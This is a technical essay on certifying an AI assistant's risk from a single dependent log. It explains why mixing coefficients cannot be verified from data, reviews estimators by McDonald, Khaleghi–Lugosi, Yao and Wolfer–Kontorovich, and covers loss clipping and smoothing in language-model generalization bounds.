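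Knowing the type of process isn't enough to determine its mixing rate either. In *Estimating beta-mixing coefficients via histograms* (2011), McDonald and colleagues note that the coefficients of ARMA models, the standard linear models of time series, shrink at least as fast as ρ^a as the time gap a grows, for some ρ below 1. But at the time, nobody had worked out how to calculate ρ or the coefficients themselves from the model's parameters.

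### A log that contains one regime out of two

In another invented example, a conversation's loss is 1 if the assistant's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the risk is an error rate. The assistant looks up orders in one of two copies of the database. With the current copy, 1% of its answers are wrong, independently of one another, and with the stale copy 50% are. After each conversation, a routing fault sends the assistant to the other copy with probability 1 in 100,000, and it stays there until the next fault. The log records which copy each conversation used.

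In the long run each copy serves half of the conversations, so the risk is (0.01 + 0.50)/2 = 0.255. But if a log of 10,000 conversations starts with the current copy, the probability that the same copy serves all of them is 0.99999^9,999 ≈ 0.90. Such a log contains about 100 wrong answers, scattered as independent errors would be. The company will find no correlation between neighbouring conversations, or between conversations a thousand apart, because errors are independent while one copy is serving.

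Suppose the company has one fixed version of the assistant and treats the log's entries as independent. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of about 0.012 and a certificate of 0.022, which is less than a tenth of the true risk. If the log starts at a random moment, half of all logs start with the current copy, so a certificate with a stated failure probability of 5% fails at least 45% of the time.

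The correct constant would have given a valid but useless certificate. The second eigenvalue of the switching chain is 1 − 0.00002, so the pseudo-spectral gap γ is about 0.00004 and nγ is about 0.4. In the Markov-chain bound of Karagulyan and Alquier, λ has to stay below nγ/10 = 0.04, so the last term alone, ln(1/δ)/λ, is at least 75, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. A company that saw no correlation in its log might instead assume γ = 0.1, which looks cautious. Its best certificate would then be about 0.195, which is false.

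### Why a valid limit on the β sum has to be infinite

Nothing depends on the two copies having equal shares or on the rate of 1 in 100,000. Let the assistant move from the current copy to the stale one with probability a per conversation, and back with probability b. The stale copy's long-run share is s = a/(a + b), and

β(k) = 2s(1 − s)(1 − a − b)^k.

The sum of these coefficients over all gaps k is just under 2s(1 − s)/(a + b), or about 25,000 in the example. The sum can be very large even if the stale copy has a tiny share, provided that switches are even rarer.

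Now suppose that a procedure reads a log of n conversations and returns an upper limit U on the β sum, and that U is correct with probability at least 1 − δ for every stationary ergodic process. (A stationary process is ergodic if long-run averages along a single path equal expectations. The two-copy process is ergodic, because the assistant keeps returning to both copies.)

1. Let P be the process in which the assistant always reads the current copy. Its conversations are independent and its β sum is zero. Pick any number B.

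2. Let Q be a two-copy process whose β sum exceeds B. For B just under a million, s = 0.001 and a + b = 2 in a billion will do.

3. Under Q, a limit at or below B is wrong, so U ≤ B has probability at most δ.

4. With probability (1 − s)(1 − a)^(n−1), a log from Q never touches the stale copy, and it then has exactly the distribution of a log from P. So this factor, multiplied by the probability of U ≤ B under P, is at most δ. For the numbers in step 2 and n = 10,000, the factor is 0.999.

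5. Let s shrink towards zero, and a + b faster still, so that the β sum of Q stays above B. The factor tends to 1. Under P, too, U ≤ B has probability at most δ.

Since B was arbitrary, U is infinite with probability at least 1 − δ, even though the conversations under P are independent. This is Bahadur and Savage's argument with a rare but very long regime in place of a rare accident that causes a very large loss. Capping the loss does not help, because mixing coefficients depend on the probabilities of events and not on the size of the losses.

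The proof also applies to the α and φ sums, because for this chain the α sum is half the β sum and the φ sum is larger than both. It applies to the pseudo-spectral gap too, which tends to zero as a + b does, so any lower limit on the gap that is valid for all these processes must be zero with probability at least 1 − δ. But a valid interval for the gap can be informative if the company knows from other evidence that its log is a Markov chain, can list the states, and sees the log move among all of them often.

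### The risk itself

The same construction rules out computing a useful upper limit on the risk directly, without the mixing coefficients, even though an error rate can't exceed 1. If the stale copy produces only wrong answers and has a share of one half, the risk under Q is 0.505. As the switching rate shrinks toward zero, about half of the logs from Q look like logs from P, so under P a valid limit falls below 0.505 with probability at most 2δ. With δ = 0.05, a company whose assistant makes independent errors at a rate of 1% would have to report a limit of 0.505 or more on at least 90% of its logs, however long they are.

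McDonald and colleagues make the same point in *Estimating beta-mixing coefficients via histograms*. Someone who assumes only ergodicity is "effectively in an n=1 situation no matter how many observations one has". If you draw one ball from an urn and it is white, you can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 95% of the balls are black. Similarly, the company with 10,000 conversations from one copy of its assistant has drawn only one regime. It has a single log, and would need a hundred independent deployments to get a hundred draws.

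Econometricians met a closely related problem when estimating standard errors for averages of dependent data. These require the long-run variance, which is the variance of one observation plus twice the sum of its covariances with all later ones. In the two-copy process the long-run variance is about 6,000, because the covariances start at about 0.06 and take about 35,000 conversations to fall by half. The estimate from a log that stays with the current copy would be 0.0099. Pötscher (2002) proves in *Lower Risk Bounds and Properties of Confidence Sets For Ill-Posed Estimation Problems* that the minimax risk (the smallest worst-case error any estimator can achieve) is infinite at every sample size for the spectral density at frequency zero, which is the long-run variance up to a constant factor. Pötscher obtains similar results for persistence, which measures how slowly the effect of a shock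 fades, and for the long-memory parameter.

### A histogram estimator and its circular guarantee

McDonald and colleagues complained that nobody tested mixing assumptions and that nobody had a method for estimating the mixing coefficients. The nearest thing they found was a test by Nobel that distinguishes between different polynomial rates of mixing. They set out to supply an estimation method.

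For a gap a and a memory length d, their estimator builds one histogram of all runs of d consecutive values in the log and another of all pairs of such runs separated by the gap. If the runs were independent, the second histogram would equal the product of the first with itself. Half the total absolute difference between the second histogram and that product is the estimate of β^d(a), a version of β(a) that takes into account only d steps on either side of the gap. Letting d grow slowly with the length of the log brings β^d(a) closer to β(a).

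McDonald and colleagues also bound the estimator's error at a finite sample size. The probability of missing β^d(a) by more than a given amount is at most two terms that shrink as the number of blocks μ grows, plus

4(μ − 1)β(m),

where m is the block length and 2μm = n. To know how far the estimate of β might be off, the company therefore has to know β. For 10,000 conversations and 100 blocks of 50, this last term is zero if the conversations are independent and about 198 if they come from the two-copy process. A probability bound of 198 is no bound at all, and a log with no switch in it can't tell the company which case it is in.

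For Markov processes with a memory of at most d steps, the longer paper proves that the expected error shrinks like √(W(n)/n), where W grows more slowly than the logarithm. At n = 10,000 this expression is 0.027. The theorem ought to cover the two-copy process, which is a Markov chain with a memory of one step because the log records the copy (McDonald and colleagues remark that their results carry over to data with finitely many values). Yet on the 90% of logs without a switch, the estimate of β(1) is close to zero, while the true value is 0.49999. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives the rate only up to a constant factor that may depend on the process and is large for a process that switches once in 100,000 steps.

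The data also cannot be used to correct for this. To choose the bin width, McDonald and colleagues join blocks of the log into an artificial process whose β coefficient they can calculate exactly, and keep the width that estimates it most accurately. If the log contains no conversation with the stale copy, the artificial process will not contain one either.

In a 2021 preprint, Khaleghi and Lugosi report that they could not verify some of the main claims of McDonald and colleagues. This doesn't refute the claims, but the 2011 proof does seem to have a gap, which may or may not be the one they had in mind. The consistency theorem covers every β-mixing process, with a memory length d that grows faster than ln ln n. The error bound behind it requires the number of blocks, μ, to be at least d and μ × β(m) to shrink to zero. If the β coefficients fall only as fast as 1/ln ln k, the second condition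 keeps μ well below ln ln n, so no choice of μ satisfies both. The result may still hold for processes that mix faster, which probably include most of those anyone would want to model.

### Counting events on finer and finer grids

Khaleghi and Lugosi's own estimators need much weaker assumptions. The estimators first appeared in that preprint, *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process* (2021), and then in a journal version, *Inferring the Mixing Properties of a Stationary Ergodic Process* (2023). They estimate the sum of all the α coefficients, or of all the β coefficients, from a single path. In outline, the method works as follows.

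1. Divide the range of the data into cells, first into halves, then quarters, then eighths.

2. Choose a block length and a gap. Count how often each pattern of cells occurs in a block, and how often each pair of patterns occurs in two blocks separated by the gap.

3. For α, look for the two events (sets of patterns) whose joint frequency differs most from the product of their separate frequencies. For β, add the absolute differences over all pairs of patterns and halve the total.

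4. Add the results over all gaps up to some limit. Let the fineness of the cells, the block length and the limit on the gaps all grow with the log, slowly enough for the counts to keep up.

Because the block length grows, the method can find a regime that isn't labelled in the log. Suppose the company has 10 million conversations from the two-copy process, with about 100 switches, but no note of which copy each conversation used. About 25.5% of the answers are wrong, and both answers are wrong in 12.5% of neighbouring pairs, against 6.5% under independence. This difference of 0.06 understates the dependence. In blocks of 20 conversations, the event "at least three wrong answers" happens in 0.1% of blocks from the current copy and in more than 99.9% of blocks from the stale one, so it almost coincides with the regime. The probability that it happens in two neighbouring blocks exceeds the value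 under independence by just under 0.25, the true value of α at short gaps.

The coefficients can't be underestimated forever, because the frequency of any fixed event converges to its probability by the ergodic theorem, so any dependence between two events will be visible in a long enough log. Overestimating is harder to prevent, because a fine grid has a huge number of events and some will look dependent by chance. To rule this out, Khaleghi and Lugosi need a limit on how much the frequencies fluctuate, and this limit contains the sum they want to estimate. A consistency proof still works, because the sum is a fixed number and its effect on the limit vanishes as the log grows.

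Khaleghi and Lugosi turn the estimators into tests. One checks whether the α sum, or the β sum, of a stationary ergodic process is at most a given threshold. Another assumes that the sum is finite and checks whether every coefficient lies at or below a given curve, for example whether β(k) ≤ 1/k² for all k. Both tests give the right answer in the limit as the record grows. In the two-copy example with a threshold of 10, the first test should eventually conclude that the β sum is larger. But a log with no switch in it contains no evidence for that conclusion, and the company can't tell from the test's output whether the log is long enough for the answer to be reliable.

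### Yao's estimator of the φ sum

Khaleghi and Lugosi left open how to estimate the φ coefficients. φ depends on the worst past event, which may be so rare that the log contains it only a few times or never. A conditional frequency calculated from two or three cases is nearly worthless. Karagulyan and Alquier also called the estimation of φ an open question. They would need an estimate for an empirical version of their PAC-Bayes bound for non-Markov data.

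*Strongly Consistent Estimation of the Extended ℓ1-Sum of φ-Mixing Coefficients* (Yao, 2026) gives an estimator that, at level c, ignores every past event with a frequency below 2^(−c). The remaining conditional frequencies then have denominators large enough to make them stable. The cut-off falls as c rises, so the estimator eventually counts every past event with positive probability. Yao proves that the estimate converges to the sum of the φ-mixing coefficients for every real-valued stationary ergodic process, and grows without limit if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the estimates of the individual coefficients converge too.

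The paper is a preprint dated 12 August 2026. It lists no journal or peer review, so the proof may have had few readers so far. It is short and uses mostly standard tools, which should make it easy to check.

Yao gives an explicit schedule for moving from one level to the next. The estimator starts to use data at 989,184 observations and returns zero for any shorter log, including the company's. Level 2 begins after more than 10^1239 observations. Until then the estimate can't exceed 1, while the φ sum of the two-copy process is about 25,000. Even with a longer log, the company's estimate would stay at zero throughout level 1. Yao first maps the data to the interval from 0 to 1, and the map sends every non-negative number to the upper half. Level 1 distinguishes only the two halves, so it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Recoding the losses would fix this problem but not the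 others. Yao says the schedule is designed for the proof and makes no claim of efficiency, and a less cautious schedule would surely do better in practice. But the theorem holds for this estimator as it stands, so an estimator can be strongly consistent for every stationary ergodic process and still return zero on any log of these losses that the company could collect.

### How long the log has to be

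The impossibility argument and the consistency theorems don't conflict, because they put "for every process" in different places. Consistency means that for every process there is a log length beyond which the estimate is probably good. A valid interval at n = 10,000 needs one length that is good enough for every process, and no such length exists. The two-copy process with equal shares shows how the required length runs away:

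| Chance of a switch per conversation | β sum | Chance of no switch in 10,000 conversations | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of at least one switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 250 | 0.005% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 2,500 | 37% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 25,000 | 90% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 2.5 million | 99.9% | 30 million |

The last column is a minimum, since a single switch is weak evidence of how often switches happen. To use that column, the company would have to know which row applied to its case.

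Yao's proof contains an inequality showing that if the φ sum of the unknown process is at most L, where L is at least 1, then the frequency of a single-conversation event in a log of n conversations has a variance of at most 7L/n. For n = 10,000, Chebyshev's inequality then bounds the probability that the observed error rate is more than 0.1 away from the true one. With L = 1, the bound is 7%. With L = 25,000, it is 1,750, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The log and the formula are the same in both cases, so the company has to get L from another source.

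Statisticians call the missing property "honesty". *Confidence Sets Based on Sparse Estimators Are Necessarily Large* (2007) discusses intervals that lack it, which are built around estimators that set some parameters exactly to zero. For each fixed value of the parameters, the probability that such an interval covers the truth converges to the stated level, but the lowest coverage over all parameter values converges to something smaller. An interval for a mixing sum built from a consistent estimator would have a worse version of this fault. Its coverage might converge to 95% for each process in the table, but for any fixed log length, some process further down the table would have coverage near zero.

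Additional assumptions narrow the set of processes that an interval has to cover. For example, *Estimating the Mixing Coefficients of Geometrically Ergodic Markov Processes* (Grünewälder and Khaleghi, 2025) estimates individual β coefficients for Markov processes whose dependence fades exponentially, under smoothness conditions. The two-copy process is still geometrically ergodic at every switching rate in the table, because its coefficients shrink exponentially in every row, though very slowly in the last ones.

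The company can, however, use a log to refute a claim that the dependence is small, much as it can refute a claimed moment bound. Yao's inequality gives a crude test. Suppose the assistant moves to the stale copy halfway through the 10,000 conversations, so that the error rate is 1% in the first half and 50% in the second. If the φ sum were at most L, each half's error rate would have a variance of at most 7L/5,000, and the difference between the two would have a variance of at most 0.0056L. By Chebyshev's inequality, a difference of 0.49 or more would then have a probability of at most about 0.023L. The company can therefore reject, at the 5% level, any claim that the φ sum is at most 2.1, and the test is valid at this sample size.

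The test has rejected the joint assumption of stationarity and a small φ sum. The same log would result if somebody had permanently switched off the current copy, so 10,000 conversations can't distinguish a stationary process with a long memory from one that has changed permanently. On the 90% of logs that contain no switch, the two halves have about the same error rate, and the test does not reject.

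## The case for estimating the constants under a known structure

The arguments against verification all rely on a possibility missing from the log, such as an accident of any size or a regime of any length. They succeed because the class of possible processes is too broad to rule it out. A company usually knows enough about its own system to narrow that class. If it can list the system's states and say what governs the transitions between them, the unknowns may reduce to a few probabilities, which a log of ordinary length can bound with a stated failure probability.

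The order database, which breaks with probability 0.01 per conversation and recovers with probability 0.04, is a case of this kind. Suppose the company doesn't know these probabilities, but its monitoring records whether the database is working at every conversation. Suppose also that the engineers vouch that the database is the only source of dependence, that it is always either working or broken, and that the two probabilities don't change.

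### Counting faults and recoveries

In a Markov chain, the moves out of any one state are independent draws from the same distribution, even when visits to other states come between them. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2022) use this fact in *Improved Estimation of Relaxation Time in Non-reversible Markov Chains* and credit it to Billingsley. The company can therefore treat faults and recoveries as independent coin tosses.

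Before opening the log, the company decides to use the first 7,000 conversations with a working database and the first 1,500 with a broken one. If the log has too few of either, the company reports a gap of zero, which is always a valid lower bound. With about 70 faults and 60 recoveries, the exact binomial 97.5% lower limits on the fault probability a and the recovery probability b are about 0.0078 and 0.031. The pseudo-spectral gap of a two-state chain is 1 − (1 − a − b)², so the gap is at least 0.075 with 95% confidence. The true gap is 0.0975.

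This limit can go directly into the Markov-chain bound of Karagulyan and Alquier. The effective sample size falls from 975 to 750. With the $20 cap, the margin rises from $13.30 to about $15.30, so not knowing the gap adds about $2. The failure probabilities add up to 0.10.

Both margins are poor because the bound replaces the variance of the loss with the square of the cap, 400 squared dollars, although the proof works with the variance itself. If someone could vouch that no version's variance exceeds 4 squared dollars, the margin would fall to about $2.10. Karagulyan and Alquier write that an empirical bound on this variance for Markov data would be extremely useful, but they don't supply one.

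The chain can have only two states even though no two conversations are alike. Karagulyan and Alquier prove that attaching a label to each state leaves the gap unchanged, provided the label depends only on the current state. The question, the answer and the cost can go into the label, so the company has to count only the part of the system that carries memory.

### Estimating the gap of any finite chain

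For chains with more states, no simple formula links the gap to a few probabilities, so the company needs a general estimator. *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2019) gave the first one that doesn't assume the chain is reversible, meaning that it looks the same run forwards and backwards.

1. List the d states. Count how often the log visits each state, and how often each state follows each other state. Add a small number α to every transition count, so that no estimated probability is zero. Dividing by the totals gives an estimated transition matrix.

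2. Follow the definition of the pseudo-spectral gap with estimated transition rules in place of the true ones, for k = 1, 2, and so on up to some limit K, and keep the largest result.

The search over k has to stop at some K. The term for k steps is at most 1/k, so stopping there can only underestimate the gap, and by at most 1/K. An underestimate makes the certificate looser but still valid.

Trying several values of k matters for non-reversible chains. Wolfer and Kontorovich give an example with three states, where state 1 always leads to 2, state 2 always leads to 3, and state 3 leads to 1 or stays at 3 with equal probability. With k = 1, the calculation gives a gap of 0, as if the chain never mixed. With k = 2, it gives about 0.295, the true pseudo-spectral gap.

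How much data the estimator needs depends on the gap γ and on π*, the long-run frequency of the rarest state. The 2019 paper gives a log length of order 1/(ε²π*γ³) for a relative error of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors and an unspecified constant. For the database chain and a 10% error, this is about 540,000. The 2022 paper shows that a cruder estimate needs a log length of only about 1/(π*γ), which is 51 for the same chain, again ignoring logarithmic factors and the constant.

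The cruder estimate keeps only every second, fourth or eighth conversation. The thinned chain forgets faster per step, so its gap is easier to estimate. The procedure doubles the skip, meaning the spacing between kept conversations, until the estimated gap of the thinned chain exceeds 3/8, and then divides that gap by the skip. For the database chain, the true gaps of the thinned chains are 0.185, 0.337 and 0.560 for skips of 2, 4 and 8, so without sampling error the procedure would stop at 8 and return 0.560/8 = 0.07. According to the proof, the estimate is at most 1.5 times the true gap, except with the stated failure probability, but it may be too small by a factor of about five. A certificate is false only if the gap it uses is too large, so the company could divide the estimate by 1.5 and use the result, if the log is long enough for the theorem to apply.

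According to Wolfer and Kontorovich, this line of work began in 2015 with Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári, who studied reversible chains. They used a single path to compute confidence intervals entirely from the data, with a width that shrinks roughly like 1/√n. Levin and Peres then reduced the required length of the log from 1/(π*γ³) to 1/(π*γ), and the 2022 result matches that rate for chains that are not reversible.

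A finite list of states also makes it possible to bound the φ coefficients from data, which nobody knew how to do in general. Karagulyan and Alquier derive an upper limit on φ(k) from the gap and the frequency of the rarest state. For the database chain, this limits the sum of the φ coefficients to about 29, while the true sum is about 15. The resulting PAC-Bayes bound is much weaker than the one that uses the gap directly. Its margin for the company would be about $60, three times the cap.

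### The probability that the estimate is wrong

To put an estimated gap into their bound, Karagulyan and Alquier divide it by 1 + ε, and they add to δ the probability that the relative error exceeds ε. For a finite chain, that probability is at most

C × d/(εγ√π*) × exp(−nε²γ²π* × min{γ, 1/C(P)}),

where C is a constant that they don't specify.

- The number of states d appears in front of the exponential, where it matters little, since doubling it there requires a log that is longer by a multiple of ln 2. But d can also enter the exponent through C(P), and π* is at most 1/d, so a chain with many states needs a much longer log.
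- The frequency π* multiplies n, and nπ* is the expected number of visits to the rarest state. The estimator can't learn how the chain leaves a state that it has hardly seen.
- The gap enters the exponent as γ³ when it is small. A slow chain visits its states in long runs, and a run of 25 broken conversations contains one recovery, not 25.
- C(P) measures how uneven the states are. It is the ratio r of the most common state's frequency to the rarest one's, multiplied by r or d, whichever is smaller.

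For the database chain, d is 2, π* is 0.2, r is 4 and C(P) is 8. With n = 10,000 and a tolerated error of 50%, the expression is about 58 even if C is 1, so it sets no limit. It falls to 0.05 at about 160,000 conversations. The binomial limits gave a usable answer at 10,000, so the difficulty here comes from the general inequality rather than the data.

The formula also contains γ and π*, which the company doesn't know. In the 2022 paper, Wolfer and Kontorovich avoid this with a confidence interval that uses only the counts, the estimated matrix and numerical constants. The interval is valid at any finite sample size for every ergodic chain on the listed states, but on the company's log it covers the whole range from 0 to 1. With the theorem's constant at 48, the largest value it allows, the lower end of the interval for the database chain would first rise above zero at roughly 50 trillion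 conversations. A company with a small chain would do better to work out limits for its own case.

### Simulated chains with 4 to 100 states

Karagulyan and Alquier tested the substitution on simulated data, where they could calculate the true gap. They used chains with 4, 10, 20, 50 and 100 states and logs of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 observations. The task was to predict a yes-or-no label from the state, and each predictor answered yes if the state's number was at least a threshold θ.

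For each number of states, the 21 transition kernels are blends of two extremes. One draws each state independently of the last, so its gap is 1. The other has two sticky states, which the chain leaves with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 per step, so its gap is almost 0. The weight t on the sticky kernel runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and the gap of the blend is close to 1 − t².

The estimate of the gap was poor for very short logs, good for long ones, and more accurate when the true gap was large. Most of the plotted points come from a single simulated log, but for 100 states and 1,000 observations, Karagulyan and Alquier repeated the experiment 100 times and found the same pattern. Estimation was harder with a very large number of states.

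Karagulyan and Alquier found the empirical bound very similar to the bound with the true gap from 1,000 observations on. For 20 states, a gap of 0.75 and δ = 0.05, the margin with the true gap is about 2.7 at 10 observations, 0.80 at 100, 0.25 at 1,000 and 0.08 at 10,000. The estimate of the gap is bad at 10 and 100 observations, but this hardly matters, because for an error rate a margin of 2.7 is useless and one of 0.80 nearly so.

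The agreement broke down when t was close to 1. Karagulyan and Alquier write that the "non-empirical" bound becomes unreliable there. This is probably a slip, because that bound uses the true gap and holds for any positive gap.

The experiment makes the agreement look better than it would be in practice. In the four-state chain, the stickiest state takes up 91% of the time and each of the two rarest states only 0.18%, so a log of 1,000 observations contains about two visits to each rare state. The estimator then relies on the added α, which pulls the rows for those states towards equal probabilities. In the sticky kernel, those rows are equal probabilities, so the default guess is correct. A rare state that held the chain for a long time would be a harder test.

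The other feature is the choice of ε, which Karagulyan and Alquier set to 0.1/n^(1/3), less than half a percent at 10,000 observations. Their theorem for a finite set of predictors requires n to exceed about 50 ln(d/δ)/(ε²γ), which is at least 14 million for 20 states and δ = 0.05. The simulations therefore compare two formulas without testing a certificate that the theorem covers. With ε = 0.5 and a gap of 0.75, the requirement falls to about 2,400 observations, and the margin at 10,000 rises from 0.08 to 0.12. A margin of 0.12 would still be informative if the probability bound for the estimate supported an ε of 0.5 at 10,000 observations.

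### An infinite chain with one unknown number

Structures other than a list of states are also useful. Karagulyan and Alquier also treat an autoregressive process, in which each value is a times the previous one plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The values range over the whole real line and the mixing time is infinite, but the single number a determines the whole process. The gap is 1 − a², which equals 1 divided by the variance of the values, so the estimator is the smaller of 1 and 1 divided by the average squared value.

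With probability at least 1 − δ, the relative error of this estimate is at most

(24/γ^(3/2)) × √((9 + 4 ln(1/δ))/n).

For a gap of 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this is 31% at one million observations, 98% at 100,000 and 311% at 10,000. The true error is far smaller. At 10,000 observations, two standard errors of the average squared value are about 5%, so the guarantee is too cautious by a factor of more than 60.

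Even large percentage errors are usable, because the certificate requires only an upper limit on 1/γ. An error of 98% means that 1/γ is at most 1.98 times its estimate. The margin grows with the square root of 1/γ, so it increases by at most about 41%. With 10,000 observations, the margin would roughly double.

These percentages assume that the true gap γ is 0.5, but γ is the quantity being estimated. If the company observes an estimate of 0.5 from a million observations, the inequality rules out true gaps between about 0.064 and 0.298. It allows every gap below 0.064, because the permitted error grows so fast as γ shrinks. If someone can vouch that the gap is above 0.07, the data raise that lower bound to 0.298, with 95% confidence. But the data can't supply the initial lower bound, at least through this inequality.

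Karagulyan and Alquier instead assume that n is at least 1/γ⁴, which at a million observations means a gap of at least 0.032, and substitute the worst case into the error term. This makes the KL divergence term about 20 times as large. Solving the inequality for γ, as in the previous paragraph, loosens the bound much less.

### The gap has to be large enough to estimate

The finite-state version has a similar condition. Karagulyan and Alquier require n ≥ 1/γ^(1/a) for some a between 0 and 1 that the user chooses in advance. They note that any positive gap satisfies this once the log is long enough, but the company's log has a fixed length and the company doesn't know γ. The simulations use a = 0.1, so n must be at least (1/γ)^10. At 10,000 observations, the gap must be at least 0.4, and about five of the 21 kernels have smaller gaps. The database chain would need 13 billion conversations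 to meet the condition.

A larger a makes the condition milder, but for a fixed ε, the probability bound for the estimate is guaranteed to vanish only if a is below 1/3. So n has to exceed 1/γ³, which at 10,000 conversations means a gap above 0.046. This is a much weaker claim than most claims about mixing, and an engineer who knows how long outages last could often defend it.

The assistant with a current and a stale copy of the database shows what happens when the condition fails unnoticed. Suppose the company lists both copies as states, but the log contains only the current one. With α = 1, the estimator fills in the stale copy's row with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and returns a gap of 0.75, when the true gap is about 0.00004. For one fixed version of the assistant, the resulting certificate gives an error rate of about 0.07, while the true risk is 0.255.

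The certificate doesn't follow from the theorem, because 1/γ is 25,000 and the log is shorter than that for any choice of a. The company can't detect this violation from the log unless it notices that one listed state has no visits. With Wolfer and Kontorovich's data-only interval, an unvisited state makes the width larger than 1, so the company learns that it knows nothing about the gap.

If the company doesn't know that the stale copy exists, it won't list it, and no interval can help. Chains with infinitely many states always have this problem. The states' frequencies add up to 1, so some states are rarer than any limit, such as 1 in 10,000, and one of them may hold the chain for a very long time. Karagulyan and Alquier, citing Wolfer and Kontorovich, state that the gap of such a chain can't be estimated with confidence without strong restrictions, even if its states can be numbered 1,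 2, 3 and so on. The restriction can be a formula with one unknown, as in the autoregressive case, or smoothness and exponential forgetting, as in Grünewälder and Khaleghi's work on β coefficients. Consistent estimators such as those in *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process* need no such restriction, but they have no error bars.

### The states of a language model

A language model with fixed weights might seem an ideal case because nobody has to assume the Markov property. It draws each token (a word or a piece of one) from probabilities that depend only on the tokens in its context window, so the contents of a full window form a Markov chain while the model writes without outside input.

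The number of states is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the window length. For example, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 tokens give 100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000 states. With the same vocabulary, a window of 100,000 tokens gives 10^500,000.

The frequencies of all the states add up to 1, so the rarest has a frequency of at most 10^−5,000 for the shorter window. A log of 10 billion tokens contains at most 10 billion windows, but the log would need at least 10^5,000 tokens before we could expect even one visit to the rarest state. A sampler that never picks unlikely tokens makes some windows unreachable, but the number of reachable windows is still enormous. Better estimators can't solve this in general. Wolfer and Kontorovich prove that for any number of states d, there is a chain for which every estimator needs a log of order d/γ. A particular language model may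 well mix quickly, but this method can't establish that by counting.

In deployment, users, tools and databases also add to the context window. The model's weights don't describe how these behave, so the state would have to include them too.

### When the states are too coarse

The company could group the windows into a manageable number of states, for example by conversation topic or by whether the last answer was wrong. But the grouped process is usually no longer a Markov chain, so the estimate can converge, with ever narrower error bars, to a number unrelated to how fast the original process mixes.

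Suppose the log for the assistant with two copies doesn't record which copy each conversation used, and the company treats "right" and "wrong" as the two states. In a very long log, a wrong answer follows a wrong answer 49% of the time and follows a right answer 17.4% of the time. The second eigenvalue of this two-state matrix is 0.316, so its gap is 1 − 0.316² ≈ 0.90. Ten million conversations would give a precise estimate of 0.90, but the true gap is about 0.00004, so the company would overstate its effective sample size by a factor of more than 20,000.

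A long enough log can expose the mistake. Under the Markov property, the chance that another wrong answer follows a wrong one does not depend on what came earlier. In this process, that chance is 49% overall but only about 3.5% when ten right answers came before the wrong one, because the error was probably a stray mistake by the current copy. With ten million conversations, the company could easily detect this difference. But most logs of 10,000 conversations contain no switch, and on those the Markov property passes the test, as independence does.

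## The case for making the assumptions true by design

If nobody can verify a constant, the company can change its procedure so that the constant holds by design. It can cap every loss at a fixed amount, use a random number generator to choose which conversations to score, or run the assistant in separate trials that each start from a clean state. The assumption then holds whatever process produced the log. But the certificate now covers a quantity related to the risk, which can differ greatly from the risk itself.

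### Clipping the loss at $1,000

To clip the loss at C, the company records every loss above C as C. The clipped loss lies between 0 and C whatever process generates it, so its σ is at most C/2. In the first example, the payment code enforced the $20 cap on actual losses. Clipping changes only the recorded loss, so the assistant can still lose $100,000.

Take C = $1,000 and the log of 10,000 conversations in which 400 wrong answers cost $10 each, and suppose the company fixed one version of the assistant in advance. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1,000 × √(3/20,000) ≈ $12.24, which is useless next to an average of $0.40. A sharper inequality takes advantage of the average being tiny compared with C. Let p be the empirical risk divided by C, and q the expected clipped loss divided by C. With probability at least 1 − δ, either q is at most p or

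p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

The left-hand side is the KL divergence between two coin tosses with probabilities p and q. Here p is 0.0004, and the largest q that satisfies the inequality is about 0.00111, so the certificate is $1.11.

Now suppose the wholesale accident is possible, with its probability of 1 in 100,000 and its cost of $100,000. It adds $1,000 × 0.00001 = $0.01 to the expected clipped loss, which becomes $0.41, and the certificate of $1.11 is a valid bound on that loss. But the accident adds $100,000 × 0.00001 = $1 to the risk, which becomes $1.40. Clipping leaves out $0.99 of that $1, so the certificate does not cover it.

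The company can trade one problem against the other by moving C. The log is the same in every row of this table.

| Clipping level | Certificate for the clipped loss | What the accident adds to the clipped loss | What clipping leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0.47 | $0.0002 | $1.00 |
| $100 | $0.57 | $0.001 | $1.00 |
| $1,000 | $1.11 | $0.01 | $0.99 |
| $10,000 | $4.35 | $0.10 | $0.90 |
| $100,000 | $32.11 | $1.00 | nothing |

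The certificate in the last row covers the whole risk of this process, but it is about 23 times too large, and the company would have had to know the size of the accident to choose that level. The company also has to choose C before it looks at the log, or accept a larger certificate. If it splits δ equally among the five levels, the certificate at $1,000 rises from $1.11 to $1.35.

Clipping leaves out the expected excess of the loss over C, which is at most M/(4C) because x − C ≤ x²/(4C) for every x. With M = 5 and C = $1,000, this limit is about a tenth of a cent. But the company cannot confirm M from any log, and if the accident is possible, the limit is $25. So the company still needs M to get from the clipped loss back to the risk, even though it could bound the expected clipped loss without it.

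### Smoothing a language model's predictions

The usual loss of a language model has no ceiling either. The log-loss on a token is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave it, so a model that gave the actual next token a probability of 2^−60 loses 60 bits. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, note that this loss has no obvious sub-Gaussian or other well-understood tail. They therefore mix the model's prediction with a uniform guess:

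smoothed probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α/V,

where V is the size of the vocabulary and α is a number between 0 and 1. No probability can now fall below α/V, so no loss can exceed log₂(V/α). For GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, a uniform guess costs log₂ V = 15.62 bits. With α = 0.01, the ceiling is about 22.3 bits. Smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most log₂(1/0.99), or 0.014 bits.

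The rest of the certificate works as follows.

1. Before training, fix a way of writing models down in bits. The prior gives a model with a short description more weight, roughly halving the weight for each extra bit.

2. Train the model so that its description is short. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, within a random subspace of its weights and rounded the coordinates to a few levels.

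3. Try several values of α after training and add the cost of that choice to the description. Choosing among eight values costs three bits.

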